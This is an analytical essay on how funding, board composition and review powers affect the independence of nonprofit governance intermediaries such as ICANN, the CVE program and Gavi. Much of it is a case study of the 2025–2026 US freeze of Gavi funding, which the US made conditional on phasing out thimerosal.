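# Independence of hybrid nonprofit intermediaries in technology governance

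## What hybrid nonprofit intermediaries are and what makes one independent

A hybrid nonprofit intermediary is a nonprofit body outside government that helps write or apply rules and draws on some mix of public, philanthropic and industry money or staff. Examples include the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which administers the internet's address directory, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose working groups write technical standards for the network and the web. Other examples are Gavi, a partnership that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and the car industry. The newest of these intermediaries check AI systems. US legislators call an outside body an independent verification organisation (IVO) if it holds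 a licence or designation to check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Several of these bodies practise multistakeholder governance, in which companies, governments, technical experts and civil society all take part formally in decisions.

### Why governments and firms use them

Governments mostly turn to intermediaries for something they lack. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) groups what they lack into four kinds: the capacity to do fieldwork, expertise, independence and legitimacy. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, has a limited number of inspectors for food imports, so it enlists independent bodies to accredit private auditors who do the monitoring.

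Another reason is that these bodies can reach across borders. ICANN and the IETF have no basis in a treaty, as *Accountability challenges confronting cyberspace governance* points out, but a firm has to follow their rules if it wants its equipment to work with everyone else's. Antoine (2026), in *Who's behind the wheel?*, therefore calls those rules effectively mandatory. Speed is also a reason. Governments regulated the internet only lightly from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, and in Antoine's account these bodies kept it running during that time.

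Firms have their own reasons to use these intermediaries. Rivals need common standards but are reluctant to accept one that a competitor controls, so it helps to have a venue that none of them owns. This works only while the intermediary is independent, or at least appears to be. If it loses its independence, it has less to offer both regulators and firms.

### Three parties and the ways one can dominate another

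Abbott and colleagues describe regulation as a relationship among a regulator, a target, and an intermediary. The regulator makes a rule to change the target's behaviour. The intermediary stands between them and may interpret the rule, help targets follow it, monitor them, or report back on what is not working. In the food example, the agency is the regulator, the accreditors and auditors are intermediaries, and the food companies are the targets. In practice, these roles can overlap. ICANN develops much of the policy it applies, and firms that must follow a standard often sit in the group that drafts it.

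With three parties, domination can run in more directions than it can between an industry and its agency. A target can dominate the regulator or the intermediary. An intermediary can dominate the regulator, for example by pressing for rules that create more work for intermediaries. A regulator can also dominate its intermediary, perhaps keeping it on to give an illusion of action. Abbott and colleagues call all of these capture. In the more common and narrower sense, capture means that the decisions of a body that makes rules or checks compliance come to serve those it ought to govern, at the public's expense. "Control" is a clearer word for a government's hold over an intermediary.

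Whoever pays an intermediary gains a means of controlling it, whether that is a regulator or the party under inspection. The alternative to payment by the regulator is often issuer-pays, in which the inspected party chooses and pays its own checker. That party can therefore threaten to choose another, as the clients of credit rating agencies could before the 2008 financial crisis.

The narrower idea of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An established industry would rather have the state keep newcomers out than give it cash, because newcomers would enter the industry and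 dilute the cash. Stigler observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. A technical standard can have a similar effect if the firms that write it choose methods they already own.

Stigler's main statistical test concerned the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where railways hauled freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. The first two fit Stigler's thesis, but the third is an ordinary public reason for a weight limit, so his figures show a mixture of motives. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010), a later review of work on European regulators,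 concludes that neither industry nor politicians systematically control them.

### Leverage from scarce resources

Capture theory starts from what an industry wants, whereas resource dependence theory starts from what an organisation needs. The founding statement of resource dependence theory is Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace its account of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. A donor who supplies most of a body's income therefore has little power over it if three others would gladly step in, while a small donor may have a great deal if nobody else will fund a laboratory that the body cannot do without. The donor may also need the body's work as much as the body needs the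 money, which gives each some power over the other.

An intermediary can depend on others for something other than money. An official of an internet standards body told Antoine that the body's work "would be worthless" if Google, Mozilla or Microsoft chose not to implement its standards.

The theory lists remedies, from loose to binding: find other suppliers, grow, join an association, form an alliance, put the powerful party on the board, or merge with it. For nonprofits, giving a funder a board seat is the delicate option. Davis and Cobb describe it as "trading sovereignty for support", because the funder gains an interest in the body's survival and a vote. They add that by the 1990s company executives tended to think it a bad idea to win over a supplier with a board seat, given a director's legal duty of loyalty.

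Many of the original tests of resource dependence theory compared whole industries, and Davis and Cobb warn that a pattern among groups can reverse among their members. For example, US states with more immigrants once had higher literacy, although immigrants themselves were less literate than natives. Wry and colleagues (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, cite Pfeffer's own later worry that the theory could amount to little more than an "appealing metaphor". The theory is a fair guide to where a funder may have leverage, but showing that a funder used that leverage requires evidence from the case.

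A funder can influence a nonprofit without threatening it. At a workshop in 2023, thirty practitioners from nonprofits, funders and universities discussed funder influence on digital rights groups. The organisers' account, OpenGlobalRights' *Unpacking funder influence over digital rights nonprofits*, distinguishes pressure from dependence, in which a funder changes its own priorities and grantees follow the money, possibly without the funder's knowledge. A discussion among thirty volunteers at a conference cannot establish how common this is, but the possibility makes a record without threats weak proof of independence.

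### Independent of whom, and in what sense

A body can be independent of its funders, of governments, and of the industry whose conduct it shapes. These groups overlap, since a government or an industry may also be a funder. Becoming more independent of one group can make a body less independent of another. Gilardi and Maggetti's index of formal independence gives a regulator a higher score if its budget comes from outside government, for instance from fees on the firms it regulates. This is a sensible measure of independence from politicians, but a regulator funded by those fees scores higher even though it is less independent of industry. Something similar happened to ICANN in 2016, when it stopped being a contractor of the US government and kept collecting fees from the domain-name business.

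Gilardi and Maggetti also suggest that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters", so one with little independence from politicians should have a good deal from industry. They were writing about government regulators. A hybrid body with a state donor and company engineers on its committees could well serve both the state and the companies, at different stages of its work.

The other distinction is between what the rules provide and what happens. Formal autonomy is independence as written in statutes and procedures, such as rules on board seats, quorums and consultation. Informal autonomy is independence in daily practice, the ability to decide without direct control by an outside interest. The distinction comes from research on government agencies, where Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, called the second kind de facto independence and asked why it diverges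 from the first. Using scores for sixteen European regulators, Gilardi and Maggetti fitted a line that predicts de facto independence from politicians:

de facto independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence

The standard error on the slope is 0.43, larger than the slope itself, and formal independence explains only 5 per cent of the variation. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were freer in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong statutes but less freedom in practice. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result shows that statutes are a poor guide to independence in practice. Antoine's statistical study of twelve internet bodies likewise found that formal rules were never enough by themselves.

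Antoine distinguishes autonomy, which concerns how a body makes decisions, from capture, which concerns whom those decisions favour. A standards committee full of company engineers has little autonomy from companies, but it may still write a standard that serves everybody.

### Five questions

Because statutes mislead and an intermediary can often be influenced without threats, an assessment has to examine who holds particular powers. Five questions cover most of what it needs to examine.

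1. *Who pays, and how concentrated is the money?* Shares matter more than the total. So do strings: core funding is money a body may spend as it chooses, and earmarked funding is money that the giver ties to a purpose or a condition. Participants in the 2023 workshop asked above all for more core funding and for funders of different kinds, according to OpenGlobalRights' *How to grapple with undue funder influence*, since companies, foundations and governments tend to run into trouble at different times.
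2. *Who can stop the money, and how fast?* The person with this power may not be the payer. A legislature can repeal a levy that it has never paid.
3. *Who appoints and removes the decision-makers?* Long terms and appointment by several parties make a board harder to bend. Recusal, the withdrawal from a decision by a person who has an interest in it, deals with conflicts that appointment rules let through.
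4. *Who may publish?* Many intermediaries cannot fine anyone, and publicity is the only sanction they have. A funder or a target that can veto or delay a report holds that sanction in its own hands. The milder form is a grantee that softens its public statements to avoid a funder's displeasure.
5. *Who can review or reverse a decision?* It may be a court, an appeals panel or a ministry, and sometimes it is the funder.

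Four of the five have counterparts in the index that Gilardi and Maggetti present, which covers terms of office, dismissal, the source of the budget and the overturning of decisions. The index leaves out publishing, presumably because a regulator with legal powers depends less on it.

### Two bodies with the same budget

Suppose two bodies each spend $10 million a year and hold $2.5 million in reserve. A law requires ten companies to fund Body A; the largest pays $2 million and the other nine split the remaining $8 million equally. A single foundation funds Body B with a grant that it decides each year whether to renew. Then each body loses its largest funder.

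| | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's share | 20% | 100% |
| Effective number of payers | 9 | 1 |
| Yearly income afterwards | $8 million | nothing |
| Time the reserve covers the gap | 15 months | 3 months |
| What the payer must do to leave | close, quit the sector or get the law changed | decline to renew |

The effective number of payers is one divided by the sum of the squares of each payer's share. For Body A, the sum is 0.2² plus nine times 0.089², or about one ninth, so the effective number is about nine. The measure is useful because it reflects how concentrated the funding is. A body with a hundred donors, one of whom gives 90 per cent, has an effective number of about 1.2.

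Body A can restore its budget by raising the other nine fees by a quarter, if the law allows, while Body B has three months to find a new funder or lay off its staff. Because everyone at Body B knows this beforehand, the foundation may never need to mention it.

Body A's position has two weaknesses, however. All ten payments depend on one law, so a single legislature can end them all at once, and the ten companies can lobby it to do so. The companies may also want the same things if they all belong to the industry that Body A oversees. In that case, the effective number of payers is closer to one than to nine, and Antoine notes that undivided corporate interests may raise the risk of capture. A pooled fund, which collects money from many payers and has an administrator they do not control spend it, keeps each payer out of the spending decisions but does not stop them from lobbying the legislature.

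In April 2025, MITRE, a US nonprofit, faced something close to Body B's predicament. MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, a public catalogue of software security flaws that defenders around the world use, under contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency extended the contract only hours before it was due to lapse, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). By then, some members of the program's board had announced that they would break away and form a foundation, citing longstanding concerns about the neutrality of a global resource that depended on "a single government sponsor". In a press release, CISA attributed the episode to contract administration and denied any funding problem. The two accounts are compatible, because an administrative mistake by a sole sponsor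 can interrupt a program just as a hostile decision would.

The remedies since then have mostly aimed to make the CVE program's funding harder to stop suddenly. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reported that a renegotiated contract had removed the looming expiry date and that, according to sources, the program appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. In June, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the yearly defence bill. Neither the contract changes nor the planned amendment adds a second funder.

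### Independence and answering to nobody

A body that fully passed all five tests would live on its own endowment, have a board that chose its own successors, publish what it liked, and make decisions nobody could reverse. Few people would want it to govern anything important. *ICANN, Inc* (2009), a paper from the Internet Governance Project, made a similar complaint about ICANN. Private corporations answer to their members or shareholders, to customers who can go elsewhere, and to courts or regulators, but according to the paper, ICANN answered to none of these. The public had many opportunities to comment, and the paper questioned whether such participation was displacing accountability. ICANN reformed its procedures when it left US oversight in 2016, but the end of that oversight raised a similar worry. The economists Thomas Lenard and Larry White had warned beforehand of a "loss of external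 accountability", and ICANN's chair, Crocker, rebutted their article point by point in *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI's ICANN Accountability Concerns*.

Calls for such bodies to be more accountable are ambiguous. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, separates five things that people mean by the word: transparency (disclosing what it did), liability (facing consequences), controllability (doing what its principal wants), responsibility (following the rules) and responsiveness (meeting the needs of those it serves). Koppell's case study was also ICANN, whose leaders had to satisfy critics with different meanings in mind, and this conflict made the organisation less effective. Controllability conflicts most directly with independence, since a body can disclose its reasoning, obey its own rules and face a court without taking orders from anyone.

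The third and fifth questions therefore bear on both independence and accountability. The power to remove a board member or reverse a decision threatens independence when a payer or a target holds it, but provides accountability when the holder has no stake in the outcome and must give reasons. An appeals panel that can overturn one ruling on published grounds leaves the body free to make the next, while a donor who can end the grant can influence every ruling without explaining why.

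Independence does not guarantee good work either. Gilardi and Maggetti cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent on paper and in practice, employed more than 2,500 people and had strong legal powers. Critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis, and by 2010 the government planned to break it up.

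## Gavi: vaccine makers on the board and a government's conditions on its money

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, helps poorer countries buy and deliver vaccines. It started in 2000 with a five-year pledge of $750 million from the Gates Foundation, and by its own count it has since helped immunise more than 1.2 billion children. A health ministry applies for support, an independent committee reviews the application, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys the doses through tenders. Recipient governments pay part of the cost, and their share rises as their countries grow richer. In 2025 they paid $301 million, 18 per cent more than the year before, and about a fifth of that came from World Bank loans, according to Gavi's board paper *Strategy, Programmes and Partnerships* (2026).

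Gavi leaves the science of vaccine safety to the World Health Organization (WHO) and normally buys only products that the WHO has approved. Its influence comes from purchasing. It pays for vaccines in more than fifty countries, so its choices determine much of what manufacturers produce and what children in those countries receive. Anyone who wants to change the ingredients or price of those vaccines therefore has a reason to pressure Gavi.

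### Who sits on the board

Gavi is a private foundation under Swiss law, based in Geneva, and Switzerland grants it privileges like those of an international organisation. No treaty created it and no state is a member. It has never worked under a government contract, as ICANN did until 2016. A government that disagrees with Gavi has no membership to give up, but it can stop paying. The health research group KFF notes in *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* that Gavi was not among the 66 international organisations President Trump ordered the United States to leave in January 2026.

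The board has 28 seats, and most of them belong to groups that have a stake in what Gavi does.

| Group | Seats | Its dealings with Gavi |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 | pay |
| Recipient governments | 5 | receive vaccines and grants, pay a share |
| Gates Foundation | 1 | pays |
| WHO, UNICEF, World Bank | 3 | advise, deliver, buy or lend; the WHO and UNICEF also receive Gavi money |
| Vaccine makers | 2 | sell |
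| Civil society | 1 | represents communities; some groups deliver services |
| Research institutes | 1 | advise |
| Independent members | 9 | none, by design |
| Chief executive | 1 | runs the staff, has no vote |

Manufacturers have two seats on the board, one for firms in rich countries and one for firms in developing countries. Gavi's *Minutes* (2025) record that in December 2025 the board filled a vacancy in the rich-country seat with a nominee of the drug makers' international federation. Manufacturers cannot carry a decision with two of the 27 votes. The independent members are the largest group, with a third of the votes, so a coalition of donors, manufacturers or recipient countries usually needs some of their support.

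Donors divide their seats on Gavi's board among themselves according to what each has committed for the current five-year period, a Gavi spokesperson told Devex, a news outlet covering development aid. Smaller donors share a seat in a group led by a large one, such as the European Commission, the United Kingdom or Norway. The rule is somewhat fair among donors, but it means that a government can lose its vote by withholding its pledge and regain it by paying. The United States lost its seat this way, as Devex reported in January 2026 in *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding*.

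### Disclosure and recusal

Gavi's conflict-of-interest policy requires board members to disclose their interests and take "appropriate action" on any conflict. Members who discover a conflict between meetings must report it then. Staff circulate the members' declarations before each meeting. The first declaration in Gavi's *Board papers* (2026) for July 2026 is from the new chair, Helen Clark, who declared no organisational interest and many outside posts, including chair of several other health and transparency bodies.

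Gavi's *Minutes* (2025) give examples of the rules in use. In July 2025 the board voted to reappoint Yibing Wu, an independent member, and to extend Wu's term as chair of the committee that oversees Gavi's investments. Wu did not vote on either decision. Recusal works well in such cases because only one person has an interest in each decision.

Recusal suits the manufacturers' seats less well. The people in them represent an industry that gains or loses from nearly everything Gavi buys, so a strict rule would require them to leave the room most of the time. Gavi addresses this partly by giving matters such as prices and tenders, which sellers should not hear about beforehand, to a smaller Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee. General policy still goes to the full board. In July 2026 the agenda included a strategy for 2026 to 2030 on how Gavi should influence vaccine markets, which matters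 to manufacturers at least as much as a single contract. The case for keeping manufacturers on the board is that they know how long a factory takes to build and which products they might abandon.

The WHO and UNICEF have a different kind of conflict, because they help govern Gavi and also receive money from it. Gavi has set aside $345 million in long-term funding for 2026 to 2030, primarily for its core partners, and the July paper mentioned a proposal to add $30 million for the two agencies. The board considered that proposal in closed session.

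None of these conflict rules covers a donor's conditions. A government representative who wants Gavi to drop a vaccine has no shares to declare and no reappointment to sit out. Yet a donor's conditions were the most serious test of Gavi's independence in recent years.

### From pledge to purchase

Gavi raises most of its money in replenishment rounds, at which donors make five-year pledges. It asked for $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030. At a summit in Brussels in June 2025 it secured about $9 billion, including money left over from the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Reuters' *Global vaccine group Gavi secures $9 billion after funding summit* (2025). The Gates Foundation pledged $1.6 billion, and the European Union and its member states together pledged more than €2 billion, according to Gavi's *World leaders recommit to immunisation amid global funding shortfall*. In July the board cut planned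 spending to $10 billion.

The foundation's pledge is a little under a fifth of the total. Gavi could survive the loss of any one payer, unlike the CVE program in 2025, which had a single government sponsor, but a loss of that size would still do damage. The Biden administration had pledged about $1.6 billion for the same five years, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*, and that sum would have closed more than half of the gap between what Gavi asked for and what it got.

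A pledge is a promise that can take months to become a contract. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Gavi's staff signed $2.7 billion of agreements. Gavi has two ways of making pledges more useful before the contracts are signed.

The older of them is the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which has sold bonds since 2006. It works as follows:

1. A government signs a legally binding pledge to pay a fixed sum every year, often for more than a decade.
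2. IFFIm sells bonds to investors on the strength of those pledges, with the World Bank as its treasury manager.
3. Gavi receives the proceeds at once and spends them on vaccines.
4. As the yearly payments arrive, IFFIm uses them to repay the bondholders with interest.

In April 2026 IFFIm sold a $1 billion five-year bond at 4 per cent interest, and investors offered to buy almost four times as much. The $40 million in annual interest is the cost of vaccinating children now instead of later. IFFIm has given Gavi $6.6 billion over twenty years.

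The bonds were designed to provide money quickly, but they also protect Gavi from its donors. A government that dislikes a Gavi policy in year eight of a twenty-year pledge could withhold its money only by breaking a contract on which investors rely. Gavi has this protection only against governments that sign such pledges. The United States never joined IFFIm, and its contribution depends on Congress appropriating the money each year and the executive branch then paying it out.

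The newer instrument is a credit line of up to €1 billion from the European Investment Bank, secured on pledged donations. In July 2026 the staff asked the board for permission to borrow up to €500 million of it. The loans must be repaid within six years, so they can cover a donor's late payment but not one that never arrives. Gavi also had an investment portfolio of about $1.7 billion in April 2026. That would cover about ten months of its planned spending if Gavi could spend all of it freely, which is doubtful.

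Gavi's bargaining position with manufacturers depends on the product. Its staff judged eleven vaccine markets healthy in 2025, but not those for rotavirus, malaria and cholera vaccines. Where few firms make a vaccine, Gavi needs them as much as they need its orders, and it has sometimes chosen to pay more than the lowest price it could get so that firms build factories or stay in the market. Its African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, a ten-year fund of up to $1 billion, openly pays manufacturers in Africa extra for this purpose. The idea goes back to the arrangement that has drawn the most criticism of Gavi as a buyer.

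### The pneumococcal advance market commitment

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year in the 2000s. Vaccines existed for rich countries, but no firm had built the capacity to supply poor ones. A firm that did so would face what economists call a hold-up problem. Once it had paid for the factory, a single large buyer could push the price down to little more than the cost of making another dose, and the firm would never recover its investment.

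An advance market commitment removes the risk by fixing the terms beforehand. In 2009 six donors committed $1.5 billion: Italy gave $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. The scheme aimed to supply 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that joined had to supply a stated number of doses each year for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, a ceiling known as the tail price. In return it earned a portion of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses, paid as an extra $3.50 on each of its early doses.

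GSK and Pfizer, the first to join, each signed up for 30 million doses a year in 2010. For each firm the sums were:

- share of the fund: 30 ÷ 200 = 15 per cent, or $225 million
- doses that earned the top-up: $225 million ÷ $3.50 = about 64 million, sold at $7 each
- remaining doses: about 236 million, sold at $3.50 or less
- average price over ten years: at most ($1,050 million + $225 million) ÷ 300 million = $4.25

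Pfizer's vaccine cost more than $90 a dose in the United States at the time.

The main critic, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), argued that the two firms already had their vaccines on the market or close to it, so the donors had paid a bonus for products that rich countries' customers had already financed. Nobody outside the firms knew what a dose cost to make. MSF asked the firms to charge $5 to vaccinate a child, or about $1.67 for each of three doses, less than half the tail price. The sociologist Donald Light had similarly argued that the design directed most of the money to extra profit. The Serum Institute of India's entry into the market in 2020 at $2 a dose gave the critics some support.

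The fullest reply came from the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Kremer had helped to develop the idea, so they were not neutral. They agreed that the vaccines were far along in development, but argued that there was too little factory capacity to supply poor countries, and that the scheme paid only for doses that firms had committed to supply. By their count, it had helped to immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in Gavi countries also caught up with the world average about five years sooner than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

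A comparison with one other vaccine cannot show how many firms would have invested without the scheme, and the two vaccines differed in other ways. Still, rough arithmetic suggests that the scheme was good value. If 150 million children had three doses each at $3.50, and the whole $1.5 billion was paid on top, the vaccines cost about $3.1 billion, or some $4,400 for each life saved, before delivery costs. Very few health programmes do as well. But MSF argued that the same money might have bought more, which this estimate does not address. Overpaying by ten cents a dose would add $200 million across the scheme's full target of two billion doses. Whether Gavi overpaid depends on production costs, which the sellers did not disclose. The Serum Institute's price is only a partial guide to those costs, because philanthropic money helped develop its vaccine, which entered the market a decade later.

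The episode also shows that an industry can benefit from a body like Gavi without winning a vote. GSK and Pfizer were the only two suppliers able to deliver, and they knew their own costs. They would have had the same advantages if no manufacturer had sat on the board.

### The United States stops paying

The United States helped found Gavi and has since supplied 13 per cent of its funding, excluding the pandemic programme COVAX. In recent years it was the third largest contributor. Congress appropriated $300 million for Gavi for each of the fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

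On 25 June 2025, the day of the Brussels summit, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the United States would no longer fund Gavi. He accused Gavi of ignoring vaccine safety but cited no evidence. Other rich countries were also reducing aid. Gavi was already short of money when its board met in July, and Devex's *A $3B funding shortfall leaves Gavi's board trying to fill the gaps* reported that it had to make difficult choices about its programmes.

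For half a year, Kennedy's objection came with no specific remedy. In January 2026 the administration told Gavi to phase out vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, as a condition of funding. Reuters reported this on the 28th in *US conditions funding to global vaccine group on dropping mercury-based preservative* (2026). The administration wanted a detailed plan with a timeline, according to *US pressures Gavi to phase out use of thimerosal-containing vaccines*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. The loss of the American board seat became public the same month.

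Congress had approved the money and the State Department formally controls it, but the objection came from the head of the health department. The health department's press secretary told Politico, in a statement that Medical Brief reprinted, that Gavi had refused to supply data and an account of how it used US funds. The arrangement gave one cabinet member an effective veto over a payment that neither Congress nor the State Department had decided to stop.

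The $600 million would expire unless the administration released it by 30 September 2026, according to CIDRAP's *US lawmakers seek answers on blocked funding for Gavi*. In May six senators on the appropriations committee, three from each party, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for its release. They included the chair, Susan Collins, and the vice chair, Patty Murray. That month Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said that Gavi was moving away from vaccines with the preservative. In June Rubio said it was time to re-engage, citing the concerns of Congress and "our goals on global health", according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*, a Reuters report. By 9 June Gavi expected the money and thought that malaria vaccines would probably get priority, subject to the board's decision, according to Pakistan Today's *Gavi eyes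 restored US funding for malaria vaccines* (2026).

On 29 July, the health and state departments announced in HHS's *Joint statement* that they would immediately pay out all $600 million, and they listed what they had obtained from Gavi. Gavi would "make every effort" to replace four kinds of mercury-containing vaccine and would set up a unit to follow vaccine science, including safety. It had stopped buying and promoting COVID-19 vaccines for routine programmes, shrunk its Geneva staff and reduced its funding for partners including the WHO. No US money could reach the WHO through Gavi. The United States expected its board seat back and would decide on future support based on Gavi's progress.

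### The evidence on thimerosal

Manufacturers add the preservative thimerosal to multi-dose vaccine vials to kill bacteria or fungi that can get in each time a nurse pushes a needle through the stopper. Rich countries mostly use single-dose vials, which do not need it, but poorer countries rely on multi-dose vials because they are cheaper. According to *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), about 14 per cent of the vaccines that Gavi supplies contain thimerosal. These include the pentavalent vaccine, which protects infants against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, hepatitis B and a bacterium that causes meningitis.

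Kennedy and allied groups have long claimed that thimerosal causes autism and other developmental disorders, partly because it contains mercury. But thimerosal breaks down into ethylmercury, which the body clears much faster than methylmercury, the form that builds up in fish.

Epidemiologists have tested the claim. In a 2003 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Hviid and colleagues followed 467,450 Danish children, some given a whooping cough vaccine containing thimerosal and others the same vaccine without it. The autism rate in the first group was 0.85 times the rate in the second (95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.20). The study found no increase, although the interval is too wide to exclude a very small one. Later reviews reached the same conclusion. In November 2025 a WHO committee on vaccine safety re-examined the evidence on thimerosal and found no causal link between vaccines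 and autism, according to a statement in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Vaccines and Global Health* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration has described the preservative's "long record of safe and effective use", according to Health Policy Watch's *US Freezes All Funds to Gavi Over Vaccine Preservative Thimerosal*.

Defenders of the American demand point out that the United States removed thimerosal from nearly all vaccines routinely given to young children in 2001. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the authorities did so as a precaution, because misleading claims were eroding public trust. If thimerosal had caused a large share of autism, diagnoses should have fallen among children born after the removal, but they kept rising. Changes in how autism is diagnosed could hide a small effect, so the Danish comparison of children within one population is better evidence.

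The two US departments also argued that children in Africa, Asia and Latin America deserve the newer vaccines that rich countries use. This argument is stronger than their first, because the replacements protect against polio or additional strains of bacteria. But these benefits come from the extra components, and the absence of mercury adds nothing measurable. With a fixed budget, paying more for each child may also mean vaccinating fewer children.

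### Did Gavi change its policy for the money?

The simplest reading is that withholding the money influenced Gavi. A donor stopped paying in June 2025 and in January 2026 stated its conditions for resuming. Gavi's chief executive offered something close to them in May, and the donor paid in July. Gavi had lost about $300 million a year, and Nishtar (2026) told the board in *CEO's Report* that the workforce would shrink by a third.

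Gavi's account differs. It told Sassmannshausen that it had begun supporting two of the replacements in 2023, that "progress has been held back due to funding challenges", and that science had always guided its decisions. Any change would need board approval and would depend on demand from countries, manufacturing capacity and price. Gavi would have reason to say this even if it had given in to a donor, so its account needs checking against papers it wrote for other purposes.

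The best of these is the strategy paper for the board meeting of 1–2 July 2026, written while the $600 million was on its way but before Washington had published its terms. It does not mention thimerosal, but it discusses at length the main replacement for the pentavalent vaccine, the six-in-one or hexavalent vaccine, which adds polio protection and so spares each infant several injections. Nearly every country that Gavi supports wants to switch. Senegal and Mauritania did so in 2025, and ten more have applied. Because the new vaccine costs more, Gavi had capped the number of countries that could switch. The staff proposed to explore a faster switch, provided that the new vaccine cost about the same as the pentavalent and a separate polio vaccine together and that total spending did not rise. They hoped that the prospect of larger orders in UNICEF's next tenders would bring the price down.

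This supports Gavi's account of the hexavalent vaccine. Interest in it predates the American demand and has ordinary medical reasons, and staff rushing to satisfy a donor would hardly have made the switch depend on price. But not all four replacements on the American list have such a history.

| Replacement on the US list | Before the US demand | Board paper, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentavalent by hexavalent | support since 2023, two countries switched in 2025 | faster switch only at equal cost |
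| Meningitis A vaccine by one covering more strains | support since 2023 | first campaign held in Niger, tight budgets may limit others |
| Pneumococcal vaccine by a mercury-free one covering more strains | Gavi's reply gives no start date | no proposal |
| Hepatitis B vaccine by a mercury-free one | Gavi's reply gives no start date | no proposal |

The American money at most sped up the first two, which Gavi already wanted to do. The last two look like additions that most likely came from the negotiation itself. The promised unit to monitor vaccine safety may be another. Gavi could have wanted one for its own reasons, but it appears in the public record as a commitment to the United States.

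Nishtar's slides attribute the cuts to Gavi's Geneva staff to falling aid and Gavi's own reform programme, although the departments presented them as a reform they had requested. The missing US money was itself one cause of the shortage. The bar on funding the WHO also had little practical effect. Gavi replied that other donors already covered the WHO's share and that US money would continue to buy vaccines, as it had before. Because money is interchangeable, such a condition limits spending only when the other donors give less than the organisation wants to spend on the forbidden purpose. At the July meeting Gavi was considering more money for the WHO and UNICEF, though HHS says a new framework for partners reduces what the WHO receives.

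The administration did not get the plan with dates that it had asked for in January. In July it accepted a promise of effort without dates, subject to approvals by a board on which it had no seat. Gavi may have negotiated well, or the administration may by then have wanted to end the dispute, since senators of both parties were pressing it to release the money, which was about to expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Sen. Collins Announces State Department to Restore Full Contribution to GAVI* gives Congress much of the credit, but the committee has an interest in saying so. The list of commitments comes only from the two departments' joint statement, and Gavi welcomed the money in a separate release.

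Most plausibly, then, Gavi kept its existing policy on the costlier replacements, began to describe that policy in the terms its donor preferred, and added some promises that it would probably not have made otherwise. But when the head of the world's main buyer of vaccines for poor countries speaks of moving away from a preservative, parents may conclude that something was wrong with it, however firmly Gavi says that it follows the science.

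The board next meets on 9–10 December 2026, and its decisions will test Gavi's account better than any statement. If it keeps the condition of equal cost, that account will look sound. If it adopts a dated phase-out of the pentavalent vaccine at a higher price, or orders mercury-free hepatitis B vaccines that countries have not requested, US funding will be the better explanation. The United States keeps its leverage either way, because the $600 million covers only two fiscal years and it has tied the next payment to progress.

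### Who was missing from the bargain

These vaccines go to children in countries that took no part in the talks between the US government and Gavi's staff. Those countries' governments hold five seats on Gavi's board and can still refuse a new product, but they joined the process after the terms had been announced in a press release.

A 2025 study in the journal *Global Governance* found that global health funds are strong on technocratic legitimacy, which rests on expertise and results, and weak on democratic legitimacy, which rests on the say of the people whom decisions affect. Gavi fits this description. It publishes targets and reports against them, including the ones it misses. In July it told its board that it would probably not reach its goal for reducing the number of children who receive no vaccines. But a mother in Niger has no vote for anyone who decides which meningitis vaccine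 Gavi will pay for, and she is represented only weakly and indirectly in that decision.

Comparison with similar funds shows that the weakness is partly a choice. KFF's *Civil Society Inclusion in a New Financial Intermediary Fund* examined fourteen global health bodies. Gavi met five of the six criteria, but it reserves only 3.5 per cent of its voting seats for civil society, against 15 per cent at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The Global Fund also divides its voters into two groups of ten, donors and implementers, and when they cannot reach consensus, a motion needs two thirds of the votes in each group. The three civil society members and one recipient government can therefore block a proposal that every donor supports. Under a similar rule, a donor's condition would need the consent of the countries it affected.

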